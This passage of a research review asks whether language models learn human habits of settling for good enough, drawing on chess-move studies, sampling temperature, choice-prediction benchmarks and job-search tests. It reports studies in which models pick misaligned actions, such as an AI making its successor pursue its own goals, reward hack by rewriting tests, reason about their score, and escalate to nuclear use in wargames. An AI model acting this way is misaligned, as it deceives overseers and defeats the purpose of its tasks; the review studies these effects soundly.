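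Payne addresses the related objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that if it had, they would have managed their crises carefully and stopped short of nuclear use, as the real leaders did. This reply is reasonable if the models drew on Cold War history, but weaker if they drew on Cold War theory, because strategists spent a good deal of time on what to do after the first nuclear strike.

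The differences between games and models also limit how much the literature can explain. GPT-5.2's training text was the same in every game, yet its median peak on Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000, was 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. In the earlier study, GPT-3.5's average score was more than twice GPT-4's, although both came from OpenAI and presumably were trained on much of the same writing about war. Models may learn the moves and the reasons for making them from the literature, while post-training and the situation affect which moves they pick. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without the writing on escalation and have both play the same games.

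## Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can test how a kind of text affects a model by training similar models on different text and comparing them. They have done this with chess games and documents about AI.

Chess records avoid much of the selection that affects other text. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on the website Lichess, which stores every move, the players' ratings and the time on their clocks. It stores dull games between beginners as reliably as brilliant wins, but it doesn't store the moves a player considered and rejected. Chess also can't show people being content with less than they could get, because a player who sees a better move has no reason to refuse it.

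### Models trained on players of one strength

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained nine models, called Maia, on games from the chess site Lichess. Each model learned from 12 million games between players in one narrow rating band, and the nine bands ranged from 1100 to 1900. Ratings rise with wins and fall with losses. The average Lichess rating was then 1525, with 5 percent of players below 1000 and 10 percent above 2000.

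Each model predicted moves best for players close to the level it had trained on. The 1100 model did best on players in the 1200s, correctly predicting 50.8 percent of their moves, and the 1900 model did best on players in the 1900s, with 52.9 percent. For players rated 1100, the 1900 model correctly predicted only 46 percent. The choice of training games therefore changed which human habits a model learned.

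Limiting how far ahead a program that plays to win can search didn't have the same effect. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, matched 33 to 41 percent of human moves, and versions that searched less deeply were no better at predicting weaker players in particular. Making Maia search through future moves lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving a maximizer less time to search evidently doesn't make it choose moves like a person who settles for a decent one.

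Yet each Maia model plays better than the people it learned from. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing the 1100 model to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, who average out each other's odd mistakes. A Lichess profile lists this model's rating as 1520 in bullet, a very fast form of chess. That rating probably overstates its skill, because a computer doesn't struggle to move in time as people do.

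### Sampling temperature and the averaging of errors

The committee effect depends on how a program picks a move from the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls this. If the model gives move $i$ the probability $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the program picks that move with probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. Lower temperatures favor the more likely moves, and at temperature 0 the program always picks the most likely one.

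Suppose that in some position 40 percent of players find the best move and 10 percent choose each of six worse moves. A model that has learned these proportions plays the best move 40 percent of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the formula squares each probability, so the best move gets 0.16 out of a total of 0.22, or about 73 percent. At temperature 0, the model always plays the best move, although most of the players chose a worse one.

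If 60 percent of players choose the same adequate move and 40 percent choose the best one, the model plays the adequate move about 69 percent of the time at temperature 0.5 (0.36 out of 0.52) and always at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature removes scattered errors but strengthens habits that most people share, including settling for an adequate move.

Maia has learned shared errors of this kind. In one position that Anderson and colleagues describe, the models predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move. Even when a player makes a terrible blunder, such as giving away a queen, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time.

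### Playing above the level of the training games

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of temperature directly. They trained three small models on text transcripts of 2023 Lichess games, using only players rated up to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for the third. They gave the models neither the rules nor a view of the board. They rated each model by playing it against three levels of Stockfish, 100 games per level, and counted a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

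At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The first model had learned from some of the weakest players on the site but played at roughly the site's average level. Both models beat their training limits only at low temperatures, as the researchers had predicted. At temperature 1, a perfect predictor plays each move as often as the players did, so its results are an average of theirs and can't exceed the best player's.

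Much of the improvement came from a few positions. When the researchers lowered the temperature of the weakest model from 1 to 0.001, its estimated chance of winning rose by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Its moves matched Stockfish's top move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. One would expect this if weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and blunder in different ways.

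The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were too uniform. In positions common enough to compare, moves varied most in the 1000 games, less in the 1300 games and least in the 1500 games. Alternatively, a small model playing without a view of the board may be unable to get much beyond 1500 however good its examples are, since none of the three models clearly did. The researchers also caution that their results show that the models removed errors, not that they can find ideas no human expert could.

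To control the errors in the training text, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented facts about fictional people and places and created simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. They then trained GPT-2 on paragraphs generated from the experts' beliefs. With 100 experts who were each right about 20 percent of the facts and made independent mistakes, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it did little better than one expert.

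As Abreu and colleagues point out, real people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a majority vote won't remove those. A model can still outperform its sources if people write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do about law. In a second experiment, the simulated experts wrote more about their own areas, and with enough experts the model became accurate even though each expert knew only a small part of the subject matter. The model benefited from the selection of who wrote about what. If the people who write about flat-hunting are the ones who take it most seriously, the same kind of selection could also make a model more thorough than most tenants.

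### When a habit of stopping disappears

In the chess example, a shared habit of settling still appears at low temperatures because most players settle on the same move. Tenants may all satisfice but stop at different flats because their standards differ. Suppose a text doesn't reveal a tenant's standard, and each time a decent flat comes up, 30 percent of the tenants still looking sign for it. After five decent flats, 83 percent have signed.

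A model that has learned this perfectly gives signing a probability of 0.3 and looking further 0.7 at every flat. At temperature 1, it reproduces the 83 percent. At 0.5, it signs for each flat about 16 percent of the time, so only 57 percent of its tenants have signed after five flats. At 0, it never signs, because looking further is always more likely, even though satisficers produced the entire record it learned from.

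If more than half of the tenants sign for each decent flat, the result reverses, and the model at temperature 0 signs for the first one. The result also changes if the text states what the tenant wants, because the model can then predict with more confidence that she will stop. Low temperatures can magnify the effect of selection too. In the earlier example, driven episodes were 5 percent of all episodes, but a weight of 20 raised them to 51 percent of the record. A model at temperature 0 choosing between two continuations with shares of 51 and 49 percent would pick the driven one every time.

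### What chess clocks add

Chess records preserve one trace of a player's search, the time spent thinking about each move. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million fast games to predict this time, the moves and resignations. They then added a search through future moves and made it longer in positions where Allie predicted that a person would think longer.

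The researchers tested four versions of Allie, along with Maia, in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. The version with this variable search played within 49 rating points of its opponents' level on average, across ratings from 1000 to 2600. Without the added search, Allie fell short of players rated about 2500, even when it was set to imitate players of that rating and always chose its likeliest move. Averaging out errors this way evidently can't replace search against strong players.

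Allie was trained on a record of how long people searched, and it learned which positions people think about longer. This is only part of knowing when to stop searching, because the researchers set the total amount of search. They chose an average of 50 simulated continuations per position and could have chosen a much higher number.

Knowing the time remaining also helps a model predict the moves themselves. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) started with a model given only the current position and the players' ratings. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points, and adding the type of game and the time remaining raised it by another 2.38, to 55.23 percent. The time information helped at every level of skill. People choose differently when they have little time to think. A model can learn this if the record includes the time, but most accounts of flat-hunting, for example,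 leave out how long the tenant had left on her old lease.

Models have become better at predicting human chess moves since Maia. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report 57.1 percent accuracy for their best model on a common set of fast games, compared with 51.6 percent for the original Maia models and 53.7 percent for GPT-3.5, a general language model. GPT-3.5's developers didn't build it to play chess, so it must have learned how ordinary players move from games in its training text. It is an example of a general model learning imperfect human choices when the text records them fully.

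### Adding and removing documents about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training text can change a model's conduct. The researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they removed documents about AI and about sinister nonhuman minds, roughly 9 percent of the total, and repeated other documents to fill the gap. The last two used the ordinary text plus about 1 percent machine-written news articles, research papers and stories in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the text added for one version and well in the text added for the other.

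The researchers then described a situation to each model and offered it two actions. In one situation, an AI is designing its successor and can make it pursue either the developers' goals or the AI's own. The table shows the percentage of choices that were misaligned, meaning they went against what the developers or users wanted. The added documents covered the situations in the first column but not those in the second.

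| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 |
| Documents about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Random guessing would give 50 percent, so the first model's 45 percent doesn't show that it preferred misconduct. The drop to 9 and 6 percent is much harder to dismiss, especially because it extended to situations the documents didn't cover. The documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, and none in situations they didn't cover.

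A 1 percent addition can have such a large effect because all of it is about an AI facing a high-stakes decision, a situation the training text would otherwise cover far less. The documents about well-behaved AI also explain why the AI turned down the tempting alternative, while ordinary accounts of human choices usually leave out such reasons.

Much of the effect survived post-training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on about two million example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model given documents about well-behaved AI. Unexpectedly, the model given documents about badly behaved AI ended up better aligned than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers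 suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to remove in post-training.

Adding the good documents late in training worked almost as well as including them throughout. Without the instruction, the misalignment rate after post-training was 15.2 percent when the researchers added the documents only in the last 1 percent of training, compared with 13.2 percent when they were present from the start. Small amounts of late text can evidently have a large influence, so the synthetic material in the later training stages of models such as Olmo 3 matters more than its share of the tokens suggests.

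The models were small and chose between two written options, and the researchers trained each version only once. They also didn't use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, the kind of post-training most likely to reward maximizing.

### Documents about reward hacking

A preliminary study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined reward hacking, a behavior closer to maximizing. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as changing a program's tests so that they always pass. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained several base models on machine-written documents. One set described a fictional Claude that is driven to maximize reward and often cheats, and the other described a Claude that never cheats. The documents discussed reward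 hacking but contained no examples of a model doing it.

In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, and those about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 percent. In a separate model called Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 percent, and the second lowered it to 2.9 percent. However, one model didn't cheat more after the first set, and another didn't cheat less after the second. A different model judged what counted as cheating, sometimes by vague standards such as whether a text was pretentious.

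The effect on reasoning was larger. The share of answers in which the largest model reasoned about getting a high reward rose from 0.5 to 7.3 percent after training on the documents about a cheating Claude. It rose to 2.2 percent after training on the documents about an honest Claude, probably because some of them explained that following the user's wishes is the best way to maximize reward. Text that discourages cheating can therefore still teach a model to think about its score.

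Realistic post-training weakened these effects considerably. The Haiku models' attempts to overwrite tests fell to zero or nearly zero. Ordinary reward hacking remained slightly more common in the models trained on documents about a cheating Claude, though some of these differences may be due to chance. The benefit of the honest documents survived reinforcement learning but disappeared after training on example answers. Hu and colleagues expect that using both methods in sequence, as developers normally do, would reduce the effects further.

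In another experiment, however, the researchers trained models to be helpful, which left them with little reward-seeking, and then rewarded them for cheating. All the models cheated more, but those that were earlier trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the others. A tendency learned from text may therefore become nearly invisible after post-training and return when later training rewards it.

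### Changing how people in the text choose

Tice and colleagues and Hu and colleagues changed what the text said about AI, while the chess researchers changed the skill of the players. None of them varied how often people in the text accept something good enough in ordinary situations. The inheritance argument requires a model to learn that habit from text about people and then apply it when acting as an assistant.

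The model trained without documents about AI had to rely mainly on text about people. It chose the misaligned action less often than the model trained on everything, which mildly supports the idea that models learn some restraint from human text. But Tice and colleagues think this model had probably learned little about the considerations involved. Refusing to deceive people is also different from stopping at a good enough result, since an honest and obedient agent could still cut a company's cloud bill as far as possible.

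A more direct experiment would train models on written accounts of everyday choices and vary the share in which the person takes the first acceptable option, say 10, 50 or 90 percent. The accounts would need to match in topic, length and how happy people were with the result, or a model might learn that settling leads to regret. Researchers could then have the models search lists of options at several temperatures, with a small penalty for each option they check. Repeating the test with every option's value shown from the start, without penalty, could distinguish models that stop searching early from models that choose an acceptable option even when a better one is shown.

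Repeating the tests after post-training that rewards success would show how much of the habit remains. The results on documents added late in training suggest that researchers could train an existing base model on the accounts, which would cost far less than training new models from scratch.

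## How well text-trained models predict real human choices

If text recorded ordinary choices well, a model trained on it should predict what people choose. Researchers can test this without examining the training text by describing to a model situations in which people made choices, in experiments or on shopping sites, and comparing its predictions with what people did. A poor match may reflect misleading text, or it may reflect changes made by post-training. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to distinguish these causes.

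### Choices between gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, used 9,831 problems in which people chose between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem. For example, a person might choose between $5 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $12. The second option has the higher expected value because it would pay $6 on average over many tries.

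People often did not choose the option with the higher expected value. The share who picked an option correlated at only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the higher expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting a person's choice, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule but at only 0.61 with people's actual choices.

The contrast between 0.94 and 0.48 is a little exaggerated. After reasoning, the model gave one answer per problem, so its predictions were all or nothing, like the rule's. The human figures are shares of people, such as 65 percent, which usually don't match the rule perfectly even when most people follow it.

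Reasoning raised the correlation between GPT-4-Turbo's predictions and people's choices from 0.60 to 0.64, but it also raised the predictions' average squared error from 0.137 to 0.160. For example, if 65 percent of people take a gamble, predicting that everyone will take it correctly identifies the majority choice but has a larger error than predicting that half will.

Liu and colleagues suggest that editing may partly explain why models' predictions lean toward expected value. Models learn from blog posts, news articles and books, and editing removes many of the logical errors and other mistakes that people make. Quality filters that favor edited text would add to the effect. But GPT-4o's quick answers don't fit this explanation very well. Its predictions leaned strongly toward expected value only when it reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, their correlation with expected value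 was just 0.28, lower than that of people's own choices. If the model had learned from edited text that people calculate carefully, its quick answers should also lean toward expected value, unless the arithmetic was too hard to do in one step.

GPT-4o could also make less rational predictions. When Liu and colleagues asked it what monkeys would choose, its answers followed expected value less closely and were closer to people's real choices.

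People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second task, models judged how strongly each of 47 decisions suggested that someone liked a particular candy. For instance, choosing it over two other candies together suggests a stronger liking than choosing it when nothing else is on offer. People's rankings of these decisions correlated at 0.98 with those of a model that assumes nearly rational choice, and at 0.97 with GPT-4o's. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2006 finding by Faro and Rottenstreich that people predict others' choices to be closer to expected value than their own are.

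This suggests another way text could misrepresent choice, even if nobody edits it. A friend who writes about the tenant's move may assume that she compared what was on the market and chose the best value, when she just took the third flat she saw. A model trained on the friend's account would learn a reason she never had. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether such accounts cause the models' errors, and they didn't ask people to predict choices in the same gambles.

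All five models in the study had gone through post-training, and developers have since replaced them with much stronger ones, so the results are weak evidence about what text alone teaches.

### Departing from expected value is not satisficing

In these gambles, people see both options from the start, so they have no search to stop early. The results therefore can't show that people satisfice while models expect them to maximize.

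Someone could choose a certain $5 over a 50 percent chance of $12 for any of several reasons. She may have an aspiration level of $5 and see no reason to risk missing it. She may dislike risk so much that $5 is the best option for her, in which case she is maximizing something other than money. Or she may have miscalculated the odds.

Some departures from expected value are far from moderate. Liu and colleagues explain that psychologists have found people tend to avoid risk when they have a good chance of winning but seek it when the chance is small. Offered $5 for certain or a 1 percent chance of $400, many people might try for the $400, although its expected value is only $4. A model that learned this habit from people would also choose a chance at a large prize over an option with higher expected value.

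A satisficer can happen to pick the option with the higher expected value, so tests of how well models predict people's choices measure something broader than satisficing. They still matter for the inheritance argument, because a model that can't predict people's choices in general is unlikely to have learned their stopping rules.

### Base models and their post-trained versions

The largest test so far uses Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. Each transcript gives the instructions, everything the participant saw, and every response in order. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it to test models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

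They scored the models by negative log-likelihood, the training penalty $-\log p$ applied to people's responses, so lower is better. A response given a probability of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.69, and one given 0.25 adds 1.39. The best model, the base model Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557. That is equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21 percent, though some responses were words participants came up with themselves.

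Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, since researchers by convention call even 0.2 small, but they are convincing because they appear consistently across model families and sizes.

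The gap has also grown across instruction-following models in the Qwen family, from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in the third generation and 0.16 in version 3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people. Better text prediction therefore seems to improve predictions of human choice, while newer post-training takes away more of that improvement. Newer base models may have seen more articles about these experiments, but that would also count as learning about people from text.

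Binz and colleagues found that models were right less often after post-training. Overconfidence can't fully explain this. A model that had only become overconfident would give too little probability to unusual responses, but it would still rank the most common response first, so it would be right as often as before.

The losses were largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up the shortcuts people use in reasoning, and that training on correct answers then overwrites them. That explanation would matter for satisficing, which is a shortcut, but they didn't test it directly.

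When the researchers gave a model details about a participant, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, its predictions barely changed (by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations). If the same holds for flat-hunting, knowing that the tenant is a 35-year-old nurse would help little in estimating her aspiration level. Her earlier choices would probably help more.

In one Psych-201 experiment that bears directly on satisficing, participants decided when to stop looking at a series of options, as in the problem that the 37 percent rule solves. Binz and colleagues grouped this experiment with other risky choices and gave no separate result, so it isn't known whether base models are also better at predicting when people stop.

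### Games with and without a history

Post-training doesn't make predictions worse in every setting. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games.

In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decided in each of 20 rounds whether to trust a seller's claims about a product. In the negotiation game, players negotiated the price of a single item. In two matrix games, both players chose between two actions at the same time, and a table gave the payoffs for each combination. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

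For each decision, the researchers gave the model the rules and the game so far, and recorded the probability it gave each possible action. They counted a model as the better of a pair if its probabilities correlated more strongly with what people did. They left out pairs in which either model gave too little probability to valid actions or both predicted people poorly. They also compared the models on games that people played only once and on choices between lotteries.

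| Decisions | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models predicted human choices better in 213 of 235 comparisons in the repeated games, but the size of their advantage varied a good deal. Among models with at least 14 billion parameters, the base model's correlation was typically 0.43 higher in negotiation and 0.36 higher in bargaining, but only 0.11 higher in the matrix games.

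Bargaining is the closest of these to Simon's house seller, because a player has to accept an offer or wait for another. The base models' large advantage there suggests they have learned something about when people accept. The advantage doesn't show that they have learned people's aspiration levels, since people also reject offers to punish a greedy opponent or to look tough.

The prompt doesn't explain the base models' advantage. Chat models normally receive text in a special format, which could have put one side at a disadvantage. But base models still won about 5 to 1 when both models in a pair received the same format, whichever it was. In bargaining and negotiation, they also kept their advantage when Shapira and colleagues told the models to predict what a human would do, or to play as a selfish or emotional person.

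Which model better predicted human choices depended on whether the players had earlier rounds to react to. In the first round of bargaining, the post-trained model won 61 comparisons and the base model won 32. From the second round on, the base model won 82 to 4. Negotiation and persuasion games followed the same pattern. As a game goes on, people reward cooperation, take revenge and test what they can get away with, and the base models predicted this behavior much better.

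In one-shot games, people behave more as textbooks recommend. The textbook answer is usually the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with it. The post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41, and the base models' 0.28. However, *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) cites experiments in which equilibrium often failed to describe people's choices in one-shot games, even those of professional game theorists.

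Teo argued that a model can retrieve the classical solution to a game from its training text. These results suggest that a model can train on text containing the solution without predicting that people will follow it. The base models learned from many of the same textbooks, yet their predictions were further from equilibrium than people's choices. Post-training brought the predictions closer to equilibrium.

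Shapira and colleagues' results on one-shot games and lotteries seem to conflict with those from Psych-201, where post-training made predictions worse in every area, including economic games and risky choices. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. A correlation can be high if a model gets the pattern right, even when its predictions are too extreme, as GPT-4-Turbo's were after reasoning about gambles, while negative log-likelihood heavily penalizes overconfidence. Psych-201's transcripts also include everything a participant has done so far, so most responses come with a history, as they do in the later rounds of Shapira and colleagues' games.

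Both studies used models whose developers release the base version. The leading commercial models are closed, so outsiders can't run the same comparison on them.

### How post-training can shift a prediction

In the common kind of reinforcement learning that Shapira and colleagues discuss, training rewards high scores but also penalizes a model for moving too far from where it started. The best possible result of such training gives each response $x$ a probability in proportion to

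$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability the model gave the response before this training, $r(x)$ is the response's score, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point.

This works much like the selection formula. If one response scores higher than another by $d$, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by a weight of $e^{d/\beta}$. The weight reflects what raters approve of rather than what people write down and keep.

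Suppose a base model has correctly learned that 70 percent of tenants sign for an acceptable flat and 30 percent keep looking. Raters then compare answers about flat-hunting and slightly prefer the more thorough ones, so looking further scores 1 point more than signing. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the weight is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which raises the probability of looking further from 30 to 76 percent. The model would then predict that most tenants are maximizers, even though the text was accurate and the base model learned it well.

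Nobody has shown that raters prefer thoroughness in this way. They could equally prefer an answer that tells a tired tenant to take the flat. Shapira and colleagues argue that raters tend to favor cooperative, fair and socially acceptable responses, so training reduces the bluffing and revenge seen in real players. They didn't measure what raters preferred in these games, but their explanation fits the results better than a general loss of ability, which would also make the model do worse on one-shot games.

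### What shopping records add

Like bank statements, online shopping logs are largely free of reporting bias. A site can record each search, click and purchase, including the searches and clicks of shoppers who buy nothing.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, with 230,965 actions by 3,526 people who had agreed to share their data. They gave models the pages a shopper had seen and the actions so far, and asked for the next action. The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-R1, got 11.86 percent exactly right. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, got 4.25 percent without extra training and 17.26 percent after the researchers trained it on other sessions from the same logs.

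All these figures are low partly because the test is strict. A prediction counts only if it matches the shopper's button or search words exactly, and two sensible shoppers would often choose differently. The models also received the text of each page without the pictures, which shoppers surely rely on. The kinds of mistakes the models made are more useful than these figures.

About 86 percent of the sessions ended without a purchase. The models that hadn't trained on the logs bought far too often, and they frequently continued the session when the real shopper had closed the window. They also tended to stick with their first search, while people searched 2.82 times per session on average. One shopper typed "tee conector", got poor results and corrected the spelling. The trained Qwen model predicted the correction, but Claude clicked on a product instead.

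A shopper who buys something from the first page of results has stopped early and may well be satisficing, so buying too readily isn't the same as maximizing. These models missed shoppers who look for a while and leave without buying anything. The logs show how long each search lasted and what it turned up, but not why people left. Perhaps nothing met their aspiration level, or perhaps something interrupted them.

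Lu and colleagues think the models bought so often because developers train and test them on completing tasks, which on a shopping site means buying something. *OPeRA* (2025), which describes a smaller set of shopping records, similarly says that researchers train web agents to take the fewest and most direct steps, while real shoppers wander. When Lu and colleagues repeated their test on the OPeRA data, GPT-4.1 predicted 21.28 percent of actions and the fine-tuned Qwen model 35.14 percent. All the models that weren't fine-tuned for the task had already gone through post-training, so the results can't show what a base model would have done.

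Later work suggests that simulated shoppers can buy too little as well as too much. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, compared simulated shoppers with real ones on a large Asian shopping site. Real users had a conversion rate, a measure of how often people buy, of 13.5 percent. Two simulators that relied only on prompts had rates of 64.3 and 31.0 percent, while two others had rates of 4.5 and 1.6 percent.

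In Tang and colleagues' test, all the simulators trained on recorded behavior bought too rarely, at rates between 0.6 and 7.6 percent. One of them, with a rate of 0.6 percent, used the method from *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025). *Customer-R1* had reported that this method matched shoppers' actual mix of actions better than prompting did. This suggests that a method that reproduces the behavior of one group of shoppers may not carry over to another site.

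Tang and colleagues also trained their own simulator on whole sessions, rewarding it for matching the real shopper's number of clicks, cart additions and purchases. Its sessions were more lifelike than those of the strongest rival, but people comparing them with real sessions still judged the real ones more realistic 74 percent of the time. A simulator can also match average behavior while getting individuals wrong. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) tested models against long records of real users and found that simulated people were too active, too positive and too much alike. If satisficers differ mainly in their standards, a simulator that gives everyone similar standards would miss much of the variation in when they stop searching.

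### Training a model on experiments

Laboratory experiments offer cleaner data than shopping logs because researchers know what every participant saw. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained further on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

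Centaur had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 on participants it hadn't trained on, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for the specialized models psychologists built for particular experiments. These scores correspond to giving people's choices a probability of about 64 percent for Centaur, 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialized models.

Llama's result is among the better evidence that text carries information about how people choose. Without any training on these experiments, it predicted choices almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for them. But the transcript it was given included each participant's earlier choices, which made prediction easier. If someone has pressed the left button nine times in a row, a model can predict the tenth press from that pattern alone.

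Centaur kept its advantage in experiments unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, Centaur scored 0.51, compared with 0.63 for Llama and 0.61 for the specialized model (lower is better). It also did better than Llama on logic problems, although the researchers had kept logical reasoning out of its training. In the later study of Psych-201, Binz and colleagues estimated Centaur's gain on tasks outside its training at 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). That is about twice the average loss from training a model to reason, though the two figures come from different sets of experiments. Further training can therefore make a model more or less like people, depending on what the training rewards.

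*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique, argues that anyone interpreting such results needs to examine the training data carefully. Psychology experiments often resemble each other even when their stories differ, so a model trained on millions of button presses may have learned how participants behave in experiments without learning how people think or choose flats.

Records of behavior may help so much because text leaves out the information they contain, as reporting bias would lead one to expect. This is hard to doubt for shopping, since almost nobody writes down the searches that led nowhere. Alternatively, a model may have already learned a good deal about human choice from text but not apply it without further training. Centaur is some evidence for this second explanation. Its training added parameters equal to only 0.15 percent of Llama's and used about 250 million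 tokens, compared with the trillions used for text prediction. It seems unlikely that so little training taught the model everything it needed to predict people's behavior in unfamiliar experiments.

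## Whether models themselves stop at good enough

Predicting when people stop searching is different from deciding when to stop, so researchers have also tested models on tasks where the models make that decision. The models often stop early, but it is much less clear that they learned this from people.

### Which job offers models accept

Economists often study stopping with a model of job search that John McCall published in 1970. Each day, an unemployed worker receives a benefit and one job offer, and knows how wages are spread. A worker who accepts an offer earns that wage forever, and one who refuses waits for the next day's offer. The best rule is to accept any wage above a fixed threshold, the reservation wage $\bar{w}$, which solves

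$$\bar{w} - b = \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\int_{\bar{w}}^{\infty}(w-\bar{w})\,dF(w)$$

where $b$ is the benefit, $F$ is the distribution of wages, and $\beta$ is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar received tomorrow. The left side is what the worker loses by refusing an offer exactly at the threshold and waiting a day. The right side is the expected gain from a better offer, added up over all later days.

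Suppose the benefit is $100 a day and wages are equally likely to fall anywhere between $100 and $200. A patient worker with a discount factor of 0.99 should refuse anything below about $187. The threshold drops to $150 with a discount factor of 0.8 and to about $110 with a factor of 0.2.

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to eight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They told each model to maximize its lifetime income, described the benefit, the wages and a daily chance of dying, and asked whether it would accept a particular offer. They repeated this with many offers to estimate each model's threshold and the discount factor that would justify it.

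The larger models usually had a clear threshold. The smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost every offer, often including wages below the unemployment benefit. Accepting such a wage is a mistake rather than moderation, since the worker would have been better off unemployed.

The average discount factors were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8. Even at 0.8 a day, a dollar due in 30 days is worth about a tenth of a cent today. So the models accepted much lower wages than a patient worker following the best rule would. Cook and colleagues note that these discount factors are well below usual estimates for people, though the study didn't have people do the same task.

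Impatience is only one possible explanation. In the example above, a worker who takes any above-average wage has a threshold of $150, the same as an optimizer with a discount factor of 0.8. As with Simon's house seller, we can't tell from the threshold alone how the worker arrived at it.

Some of the results look more like a rule of thumb than a calculation. The models' thresholds rose with the average wage, as they should. A higher chance of dying should lower the threshold, because the worker has less time to benefit from a better job. But it had no clear effect on seven of the models, and it raised the threshold of the eighth, OLMo 2. This evidence is limited, because the researchers may have varied the chance of dying only slightly, in which case the correct adjustment would also be small.

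The wording also affected the estimates. Gemma 3's estimated discount factor was 0.24 higher in the job-search version than in a version about selling a financial asset, while Phi 4's was 0.38 lower. Such results are hard to attribute to one stable level of patience or one stable standard for what is good enough.

The study also partly tests the effect of further training. Microsoft made two reasoning models from Phi 4, one of them with reinforcement learning. Phi 4 had already been post-trained, although the paper calls it a base model, so the comparison is between less and more post-training. The reasoning models were less consistent about their thresholds. According to the paper's regression, they were more patient than Phi 4 in the job-search version, with discount factors of about 0.55 and 0.46 compared with 0.20. In the asset version they were less patient, at 0.35 and 0.46 compared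 with 0.58. More training therefore didn't consistently lead to longer searches.

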